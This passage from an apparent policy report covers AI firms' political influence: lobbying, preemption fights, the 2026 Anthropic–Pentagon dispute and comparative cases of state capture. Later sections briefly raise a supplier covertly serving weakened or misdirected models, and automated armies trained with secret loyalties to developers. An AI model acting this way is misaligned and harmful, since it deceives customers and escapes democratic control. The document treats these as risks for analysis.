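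The threat of spending can also influence politicians who never become targets. Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, has $20 million and promises to spend $10 million against any member of Congress who votes for a safety-testing bill, though it can afford to attack only two. If 40 members vote for the bill, each has a 1-in-20 chance of being attacked. But a member who expects the other 39 to back down also expects to be a target, so she backs down too. Halden can block the bill without spending anything, much as Putin's prosecutors kept the oligarchs quiet by charging them one at a time. A would-be candidate may make the same calculation and decide not to run.

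Such threats don't appear in spending reports, so the $79 million could understate the networks' influence. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. In 2024 the groups spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, and Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost his seat. In 2026 they spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won, so members of Congress now have less reason to be afraid. The New York result is less clear, because a legislator who wrote an AI law lost after opponents spent $8 million, though the spending may not have caused the loss.

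### The attempts to override state law

Leading the Future's main aim, a national rulebook, had failed in Congress before the network began campaigning. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State officials of both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Republican leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn, but left it out.

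President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The White House also pressured individual legislators. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes how it urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia complained about AI super PACs during his state senate campaign and won his race in June. Leading the Future was still seeking a national override of state AI laws in November 2026, and a Democratic Congress seems less likely to grant one on its terms.

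Veto players usually help a firm that profits from having no rules, because they can block new laws, but federalism weakens this advantage. When Congress does nothing, California and New York can still legislate. To override their laws through Congress, AI companies must win over both houses, usually including 60 of the 100 senators. An executive order needs only the president. The industry got more from the president than from Congress, even though it had spent far more on congressional elections, but the president also had his own reasons for opposing state regulation.

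### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known study of whether money controls American politics is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans at the median income and at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

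Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 per cent of the time when only one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 per cent of the time when four in five did. Once they had accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of the average citizen made almost no difference. Business groups had roughly twice the effect of groups with a mass membership, such as trade unions.

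Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53 per cent of those (about 98) and the middle on 47 per cent (about 87), a split too even to suggest an oligarchy. Gilens and Page answered that people in the middle may get what they want only because the rich happen to want it too. If both groups favour testing AI systems and Congress requires it, no one can tell from the vote which group Congress listened to.

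The dispute matters less for AI because Gilens and Page's affluent citizens are voters with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, not owners of AI companies. Many of them dislike having data centres near their homes. The finding on business groups is more relevant, and the critics' point about overlapping opinions does not refute it. But the study covers only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, so a clause that nobody had heard of would not be in the data.

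### Clauses that nobody reads

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins on such clauses. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Company managers mostly got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared about takeovers and politicians depended on managers' expertise. Business representatives often sat on the committees that drafted the rules. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, politicians had to think about voters, and the managers' advantage shrank.

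American AI policy fits this pattern fairly well. The industry lost badly on data centres and electricity bills, which voters notice. The override failed after governors and campaigners had drawn public attention to it. Fewer people noticed when lawmakers dropped limits on selling AI chips to China from the defence bill for 2026. Bloomberg Government reports that Nvidia was lobbying on the semiconductor trade at the time. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that the company's lobbying budget in 2025 was seven times that of the year before. This does not yet prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the administration also wanted to allow the sales and might have succeeded without Nvidia's help.

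A small change in a bill's wording can be worth more to an AI firm than a seat in Congress. Suppose a bill requires tests for software that "decides" which patients get surgery first, and a firm called Halden persuades the committee to exempt software that "assists a clinician's decision". Halden's program produces a ranking that a doctor signs, so the bill would no longer cover it. Halden's lobbyists need to convince only a few staff members, who may sincerely think the new wording is clearer. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October 2026, far more than most voters could follow.

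Issues that the public ignores can become prominent. Few people outside local government used to care about permits for data centres, but by 2026 people were voting on the basis of them. A company that relies on public inattention therefore has to expect that a journalist, an accident or a rival may draw attention to the issue.

### When the rivals agree

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the New York primary, so their money partly cancelled out. In Gilens and Page's data, equally strong interest groups on opposite sides of a proposal would likewise count as having no net position. Neither the primary nor the data can show what a single company could do with the whole industry's budget and no rich opponent.

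Rival firms already agree on some policies. Anthropic has lobbied for faster data-centre permits, according to Legis1, even though Public First campaigns against Leading the Future on regulation. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big business wrote the AI regulations itself and so has no need to capture them. If he is right, the industry could benefit even if Public First wins.

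We may therefore learn more about a dominant firm from the votes on data centres than from the races for Congress. AI developers broadly wanted the data centres, but voters rejected them almost everywhere they had a direct say. Voters have no direct say on chip exports or the wording of a safety test, however, and much of the organised opposition to one AI company now comes from another. When Leading the Future attacked Bores, a network backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million in response. If Halden had no competitors, its opponents would have to raise that money elsewhere.

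## The United States: presidential pressure on AI firms

AI companies spent heavily on congressional races in 2026, but the president can help or hurt them much faster than Congress can. He directs the agencies that buy software, license exports and bring prosecutions. In February 2026, a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over two contract terms grew within days into a ban across the federal government.

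### Two limits on Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed, relying mostly on undisputed facts.

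The terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

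The department also had a serious argument. Commanders plan around the tools they have, and an elected government, not a supplier, is supposed to decide which lawful operations go ahead. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put this kind of clause in every AI contract, so the demand did not single out Anthropic.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the company supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. It is unclear whether the 1950 law can force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered, and Hegseth did not test this.

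### The ban and the lawsuit

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which, as worded, would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for internal tasks such as payroll.

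The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off access within days. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and OpenAI quickly announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

After the announcement, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, set out the formal reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

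Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures 17 days later, and on 27 August she ruled most of them unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. She also found that the law Hegseth had cited, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage military systems, did not apply to Anthropic.

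Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military installed it, and the government's lawyers then cited the risk that a future version might arrive already tampered with. Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

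### A second court disagrees

Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies can challenge decisions under it only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

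On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges answered that the company shapes how each new version behaves, and that the military cannot keep using an old version for ever.

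Suppose Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, sells the army a planning program and openly trains each new version to refuse to select targets. On the majority's reading, Halden has used its control of the design to withhold a function, so the army may treat it as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deception and sabotage. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

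The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But they also disagreed about what the government had done. Lin concluded that it had retaliated against speech, while the appeals court concluded that it had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential term. Lin's view fits the breadth of the February measures better, since banning unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing to secure the army's software. The appeals court's view is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from military systems.

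Commentators split along similar lines. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. Thayer, writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

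On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

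| Measure in 2026 | Who took it | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, 24 February | Hegseth | He did not carry it out |
| Order to all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February | Trump | Lin suspended it in March and ruled against it in August |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, 27 February | Hegseth | Lin suspended it in March and ruled against it in August |
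| Label under the older supply chain law, 3 March | Hegseth | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law, 3 March | Hegseth | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | The department lifted them on 30 June |

The government was likely to appeal against the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael announced a week after the ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk. His statement was accurate, though it sounded defiant, because the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force. Anthropic therefore kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a regular customer, at least for now.

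### Export controls, early access and public shares

The export controls covered two of Anthropic's newest models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the department never explained why it had imposed the controls.

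The controls came after the Pentagon dispute, but the timing does not prove they were a punishment. Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model for finding and fixing security flaws, and a government has good reason to worry about who else could use such a tool. But without an explanation, other companies cannot tell whether they need better security or better relations with the White House to avoid similar controls.

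Export controls are also harder to fight in court than the February ban, because Congress has exempted them from most of the ordinary rules for reviewing agencies' decisions. Suppose Halden earns $12 billion a year, half of it abroad. If a court took six months to lift a ban on exports, Halden would lose $3 billion, so it might accept an unlawful demand that would cost it $1 billion.

In June 2026 the president also issued an executive order on early government access to new models. Early access lets officials test a model and repair their own networks before criminals can use the model. Anthropic had already briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it to outsiders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies and can compel a private company only if Congress has given the president that power by law. But a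 company that needs contracts or export permission may find it hard to refuse even a voluntary request. If officials can also delay a release, they can use a safety test to bargain over something else.

There were also proposals in 2026 for the public to own shares in AI companies. The government had recently taken stakes in other industries. In August 2025 Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign, then met him. Two weeks after that demand, the government agreed to take almost 10 per cent of the company. The government paid about $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already promised Intel. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

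A golden share, of the kind China uses in technology companies, can give a government more control than a large passive stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the president received a golden share that lets him block certain plant closures. That September, the administration objected to US Steel's plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, and the company dropped the plan.

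Public ownership could also increase a company's influence over the state. If the government owned 10 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, its stake would be worth $100 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would cost the Treasury $5 billion on paper, and the company would cite that loss when lobbying Congress against the rule. Placing the stake in a fund that had no voting rights and was run independently of the president would make it harder for him to direct the company, but the government would still have this conflict of interest.

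### Elon Musk inside the coalition

Anthropic had few allies in the administration, whereas Elon Musk was briefly one of its most powerful members. Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. In January 2025 he began leading the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and cancelled contracts across the government. In selectorate theory's terms, he had joined the winning coalition.

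The White House told a court in February 2025 that Musk was an adviser with no authority to make decisions. Meanwhile, his team was helping to dismantle the US foreign aid agency and had sought access to the Treasury's payment systems. Musk's role was close to informal rule over parts of the government, although he owed his influence to the president rather than to anything his companies supplied. In March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, were in charge of staffing. Musk also failed to talk Trump out of high tariffs.

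Musk's gains are hard to value in dollars. Staff cuts hit some of the agencies that were investigating his companies. Senate Democrats, who were not neutral, estimated in a report that the companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability to the federal government. Trump also chose an associate of Musk's, Jared Isaacman, to run NASA, one of SpaceX's main customers.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and Trump withdrew Isaacman's nomination almost immediately. On 5 June the two men quarrelled publicly over a tax and spending bill. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then regularly taking astronauts to the space station, but backed down within hours. Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day, roughly 500 times what Musk had spent on the election.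 Its shares recovered most of the loss within about a week.

SpaceX kept its contracts after the administration reviewed them and reportedly found that NASA and the Pentagon could not do without most of them. In July 2025 xAI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, the same as Anthropic's, and in February 2026 it reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" terms for classified work. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November 2025, and the Senate confirmed him. Tesla did worse because Congress ended a tax credit for electric car buyers, but lawmakers had planned this before the quarrel.

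Trump could take away Musk's influence over appointments without losing anything, but he could not replace SpaceX's rockets. Similarly, a service that the government cannot get elsewhere would protect a dominant AI firm better than campaign money or friendship.

### Nationalisation, dependence or favour

Some observers think the United States is already carrying out "soft nationalisation", in which the government gains control of AI companies' main decisions without buying them. The research group Convergence Analysis predicted in 2024 that the government would add controls over AI labs step by step instead of taking them over outright. The government's early access to models, its export controls and its demand that companies allow all lawful uses fit this prediction. These measures push AI companies toward the absorption end of the scale from absorption to informal rule.

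However, a government that had nationalised Anthropic, even softly, could have deleted two clauses from its contract. OpenAI did reach a deal, which it said included its own safeguards, but Amodei dismissed these in an internal memo as "safety theater". Companies accept customers' terms all the time, though, and this does not by itself mean that the customer controls them. Better evidence of soft nationalisation would be the government deciding what the labs build or who else they sell to. It briefly did decide who else they could sell to, through the export controls.

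Others argue that the government needs the labs too much to coerce them, but this need did not prevent the ban. The military did give itself six months to remove Claude, and Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a threat. In April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. But the government needs only some frontier lab, and in 2026 it could choose among several; Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors".

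A different criticism is that personal favour is replacing rules. The president announced Anthropic's punishment before anyone had written down the reasons, and he dropped his opposition to Intel's chief executive within weeks. In August 2025 the chip designer Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences, though no general law required this. If success depends on the president's goodwill, companies have good reason to keep quiet. In Anthropic's case, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI.

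Favour seems to best explain the speed and breadth of the February ban, and dependence explains why officials went on working with the company they had banned. But rules still mattered. Anthropic won a court order in less than three weeks, kept its property and continued to criticise the government. No Russian oligarch or Chinese founder who crossed the ruler had comparable protection.

### How exposed is the United States?

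An AI firm is unlikely to rule the United States informally while the government can choose among several capable suppliers. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, but a supplier that refuses a job has no veto if a competitor will do it. The accusation would be stronger against a sole supplier. If Halden ran the army's logistics and nobody else could, any condition in its contract would in effect be military policy. Even then, Halden would have to deal with Congress, the courts and the states, so it would be more likely to capture little-noticed rules than to control the presidency.

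A president who commandeers a firm is the more immediate risk. The Trump administration has already tried to dictate how the military may use a company's AI, and the D.C. Circuit has approved one of its methods. The main limits on a president are probably legal. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. But Congress has since given presidents broad powers over procurement and exports, and the steel case offers little protection against a president who uses them. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may bring more oversight, but a new law limiting these powers would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

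An alliance between a president and a firm is probably less likely than a partial takeover, but it would be more dangerous. The firm could supply AI for surveillance without questioning how it was used, and the president could give the firm contracts, exclude its competitors and override state laws that restrict it. Each would also protect the other from the institutions that might stop them.

Courts would be less useful against an alliance. Anthropic's case reached a judge because the company objected to what the government wanted. If Halden agreed to help watch Americans, it would have no reason to sue, and the people it watched might never find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

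A contract that allows only lawful uses might not help much either, because the government's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. After the September 11 attacks, they secretly approved warrantless wiretapping, and the public learned of it only four years later.

Musk's break with Trump suggests that such alliances can be short-lived, since each side has its own ambitions and can find other partners. An alliance would be more durable if the firm had no capable competitor and the president had no other way to get its technology. Even then, employees might expose what the firm was doing. Staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

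## What the cases share, and whether AI changes the pattern

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, neither side gained control of the other. Many older contests between firms and rulers had a clear winner. Five conditions help explain the difference: whether the state could coerce the firm's owners and seize its assets, whether it could replace the firm, how many veto players the firm had to win over, how much expertise the state had, and whether an outside power protected the firm.

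| Case | State could coerce | State could replace firm | Veto players | State expertise | Outside protector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras, Zemurray, 1911 | Hardly | Partly | Few | Low | Weak | He helped install a president |
| Liberia, Firestone, 1926–35 | Partly | No | Few | Low | Weak | It controlled state borrowing, then had to ease its terms |
| Guatemala, United Fruit, 1954 | Yes | Hardly | Several | Some | Strong | Washington removed the president |
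| Moldova, Plahotniuc, 2010s | Hardly | Yes | Few | Low | None | One oligarch captured the state |
| Russia, oligarchs, 1990s | Hardly | Partly | Several | Some | None | Rival businessmen captured parts of the state |
| Russia, Yukos, 2003–04 | Yes | Yes | One | Some | None | The state absorbed its main unit |
| Indonesia, Suharto's cronies | Yes | Yes | One | Some | None | They kept favours while he ruled |
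| Philippines, Lopez family, 1972 | Yes | Yes | One | Some | None | Marcos took their companies |
| China, Ant Group, 2020–23 | Yes | Yes | One party | High | None | The state restructured it |
| Abu Dhabi, G42 | Yes | Partly | One | Some | Partial | The ruling family controls it |
| South Korea, Samsung since 1987 | Partly | No | Many | High | None | Bargaining, with some captured rules |
| El Salvador, Google, 2023 | Hardly | Partly | One | Low | Possible | It gained privileges by law |
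| United States, Anthropic, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Many for a law, one for an order | Some | None | It lost military work but kept its limits |

These scores are rough judgements. The cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them, so they can suggest a pattern but not prove one.

Where one ruler or a few people could decide, either the state or the firm usually dominated the other, depending on whether the state could coerce the firm. Putin, Marcos and the Chinese Communist Party controlled the police, and they subdued or absorbed the firms that worried them. The governments of Honduras and Moldova lacked that power over Zemurray and Plahotniuc. Where many people had to agree, as in South Korea and the United States, firms and officials bargained. This fits the inference from selectorate theory that a small winning coalition pushes a country toward either absorption or informal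 rule.

El Salvador is an exception. It can hardly coerce Google, and one man makes the main decisions, yet there is no sign that Google rules the country. This is probably because El Salvador matters too little to the company, whereas Zemurray's fortune depended on Honduras.

No single firm informally ruled a whole country in any of these cases. Zemurray came close, but his demands hardly went beyond the banana business. Plahotniuc had wider power, but he also led the governing party, so he was as much a politician as a businessman.

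An outside power was decisive only when it was willing to use force, as in Guatemala. The state's own expertise seems to have had more effect on which rules a firm could capture than on who ruled. Samsung was hard to replace, but its heir still went to prison. None of the cases, however, combines a firm that nobody could replace with a ruler who had full control of the police. A dictator facing a dominant AI firm would be in that situation, so these cases do not show how it would end.

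### State capture in 172 countries

Kaufmann's State Capture Index allows a broader check of this pattern. It covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022 and combines 19 existing measures into three components.

- Rule of law: corruption in the legislature, the courts, the top of the executive and the media, and how far the high court lacks independence.
- Political access and policy: whether wealth brings political power, whether parties disclose donations, whether politicians buy votes, whether public spending goes to favoured groups, and how widely leaders consult and how well they justify their policies.
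- Conditions that make capture easier: half of this component comes from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a set of ratings of how well countries are governed. The other half comes from the shares of income and wealth that go to the richest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

The measures in the first two components come from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that surveys experts on each country. Kaufmann ranks the countries on each component from 0 (least captured) to 100 (most captured) and averages the three ranks. He warns that differences of less than five to eight points mean little.

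Autocracies tend to score high, though Kaufmann grants that this is partly built into the measure. If a president controls the judges, for example, the high court is not independent, whatever the country's businessmen do. Scores among democracies range from very low in the Nordic countries to much higher in some other rich democracies. This spread is consistent with the table, where elections alone did not prevent capture.

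The United States and Chile rank much worse on capture than on corruption. Kaufmann argues that this is because corruption measures mostly pick up bribes and stolen funds. In countries with working courts, powerful people have good reason to change the law instead of breaking it.

The way he built the index probably also contributes. Suppose a rich democracy ranks 10 on the rule of law, 35 on political access, 15 on governance and 75 on inequality. Governance and inequality together form the third component, which is about 45, so the overall score is (10 + 35 + 45) ÷ 3 = 30. If the country ranked 15 on inequality too, its score would be 20. A third of its score therefore comes from its high inequality, even though high inequality doesn't necessarily mean that the rich write the laws.

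The American score rose substantially after 1996, most sharply after Donald Trump took office in 2017, and then fell slightly. By the end of the period, the United States had caught up with Chile. The index does not cover the events of 2025 and 2026. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* gave the United States 64, its lowest score, on a scale where 100 is the cleanest. However, that index would miss much of the capture that is legal.

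Scores can also improve. Between the first and last three-year periods, 61 countries moved up or down by at least ten points. Ukraine's score has fallen over the past decade or so, and Armenia's rose sharply and then fell a long way.

The index cannot by itself show whether firms or officials are in charge, because none of its 19 measures identifies the captor. A court that took orders from Halden, the software company from the earlier examples, would score as badly as one that took orders from a president. Russia's score worsened substantially over the period, even though Putin had subdued the oligarchs. China's also worsened while the party boasted of its progress against corruption, according to *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard* (The Economist, 2025).

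Kaufmann suggests reading high scores as capture of the state in democracies and capture by the state in autocracies, but this is only a rough guide. The Economist's article argues that the United States is at risk of both, from a president who claims powers he should not have and from very rich businessmen such as Elon Musk.

Researchers can ask people directly who has captured a state. Kaufmann (2025), in *From Corruption to Governance to the ‘Elephant in the Room’*, presents a survey from 2000 in which firms and officials in Peru identified the private groups with undue influence on the state. The choices included foreign companies, organised crime and trade unions. In the 2002 round of the post-communist survey, managers reported how much recent laws had been influenced by groups such as dominant firms, the army, foreign governments and people with personal ties to political leaders.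 A survey today could add AI suppliers, though many managers would not know how much influence those suppliers had.

### Four ways an AI firm is different

AI firms differ from most of the companies in these histories in four ways that affect their power over a state. Whether each difference increases or reduces that power depends on the regime.

| Difference | Lobbying-heavy democracy | Personalist autocracy | Single-party state | Weak state |
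|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can withdraw software at once | Helps the firm a little | Helps the firm | Helps the firm a little | Helps the firm a lot |
| Data centres cannot move | Helps the state, but gives the firm more reason to lobby | Helps the ruler | Helps the party | Little effect, because it hosts few |
| The firm can supply administration and coercion | Helps the firm or the president | Helps whoever controls the systems | Helps the party | Helps the firm |
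| States control chips and power | Helps the United States government | Mostly helps the foreign state that allows chip exports | Helps the party, unless foreign states cut off chips | Helps the firm's home government |

A banana company that stopped its trains left its own fruit to rot, whereas Halden could cut off a ministry in seconds and lose only that ministry's fees. It might not need to cut off the service at all. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that a supplier could give customers it disliked a weakened or misdirected version, and that they might find this hard to prove. For example, if a tax office's software began to miss one fraud in five, most people would blame the tax office.

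A weak state has the fewest staff to fall back on. A dictator could arrest Halden's local managers, and a ruling party could demand a working copy of the software in advance. In a democracy, a threat to withhold the software may backfire. The D.C. Circuit has already let the American military exclude a supplier partly because the supplier could withhold a function. Any firm that carried out such a threat would also give its other customers a reason to leave.

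Data centres give the state something to seize, and they may also make their owners more anxious to control the government. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that owners accept democracy more readily if they can move their wealth out of the government's reach, because voters then cannot tax it heavily. The owner of an oil well cannot move it. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, asks whether computing power will turn out to be like oil in this respect, which would be bad for democracy.

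Data centres only partly resemble oil. Their buildings and power lines stay where they are, but their chips can be moved and go out of date. Suppose Halden keeps $10 billion of chips in a country and replaces a fifth of them every year. A government that seized them would hold a valuable asset at first, but after five years all of them would be old, and Halden would have installed their replacements elsewhere. Weak states are worse off than before. Firestone's inability to move its rubber trees helped Liberia get better terms, but a country that receives its AI over the internet may have nothing to seize.

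Most of the earlier companies had money but relied on the state's police and officials. An AI firm could supply some of the work that police and officials do. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader who needs that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, which might not be necessary with AI systems.

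Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of an automated army. Its developers could train it to obey one official instead of the law, which would favour the ruler. They could also give it a secret loyalty to themselves, or someone could hack it, and a firm could benefit from either. A ruling party would probably have its own engineers inspect such systems. A personalist ruler may have nobody he trusts who can do this.

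AI of this kind would also take power away from a firm's rivals. In the earlier model, allies with powers of 3, 4 and 5 together expel a firm with a power of 10, but the firm could rule alone if just over one unit of power passed from them to it. Such a shift could happen if the army and the security service came to rely on the firm's systems. In a democracy, automation would remove some of the officers and civil servants who can refuse an unlawful order. AI might let a weak state collect taxes properly for the first time, but the state would lose that ability if it fell out with its supplier.

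The state's control over chips and electricity works in the opposite direction, but few states have much of it. Carvalho reported in January 2025 that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made 92 per cent of the world's advanced processors and Samsung the rest, and that one Dutch company made the machines that print them. The United States and its allies can therefore put pressure on AI firms almost anywhere. Most other governments control only electricity and building permits. Abu Dhabi's ruler firmly controls G42, but G42 still needs American permission to buy the chips it wants.

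Chip controls also take effect slowly, because a firm that cannot buy new chips can keep running its existing models for years. In a week-long crisis, the firm could do more damage by withdrawing its software than a state that controls the chips could do by withholding them, though the state would have the advantage in a dispute that lasted several years.

### Would rulers still need their citizens?

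AI could also make rulers and firms less dependent on everyone else. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues this without equations and presents it as a worst case that may well not happen.

His account begins with Western governments that want to stay ahead of China and need economic growth to pay for pensions and health care. They exempt AI firms from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, limit competition and protect the firms' secrets. The leading firms and the security services gradually merge into what he calls the "AI complex". Government backing lets these firms borrow cheaply and buy up energy suppliers and chipmakers. They can also raise prices for customers that have already dismissed the staff who did the work. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls, and the government has to make a deal with the AI firms to pay for its basic functions.

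If this happened, absorption and capture would occur together. Officials would make some of the firms' main decisions, while the firms would influence what the government could afford. Such a country would be hard to place on the scale from absorption to informal rule.

This part of the argument assumes that advanced AI stays expensive and that few firms can build it. Carvalho thought this had become less likely after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap and capable open model in January 2025. His next argument does not depend on that assumption. He argues that the rich have supported public schools, health care and the vote partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. If machines did the work and helped to suppress protest, the rich would have less reason to support these things.

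He gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. The family sells cars, pays wages and spends the profit on food and servants, and the state taxes almost every step. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, it no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so the state has little left to tax. The family also does not need other people's children to go to school.

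Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from a review of historical research. European governments passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when they needed large armies and taxes to pay for them. Industrialists later needed educated workers. There is less evidence that rulers gave in because they feared armed citizens, since countries where many people own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Automated weapons and work would weaken the two better-supported reasons. However, the review focuses on transitions that rulers led and leaves out revolutions, so it may exaggerate how much rulers' calculations mattered.

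Voters might try to slow automation. *Towards a Political Economy of Automation* (Jacobs and Zamparelli, 2025) models a society that votes on how much to automate. Suppose a typical voter earns $40,000 in wages and $2,000 from investments, and a new technology would cut wages by 10 per cent and raise investment income by 50 per cent. She would lose $4,000 and gain $1,000, so she votes against it. Someone with the same wage and $400,000 from investments would gain $196,000 overall. In the model, one vote per person leads to less automation than a competitive market would produce, while one vote per dollar may lead to too much. Concentrating wealth further strengthens both effects. A firm that had captured the state could therefore speed up automation and weaken voters further.

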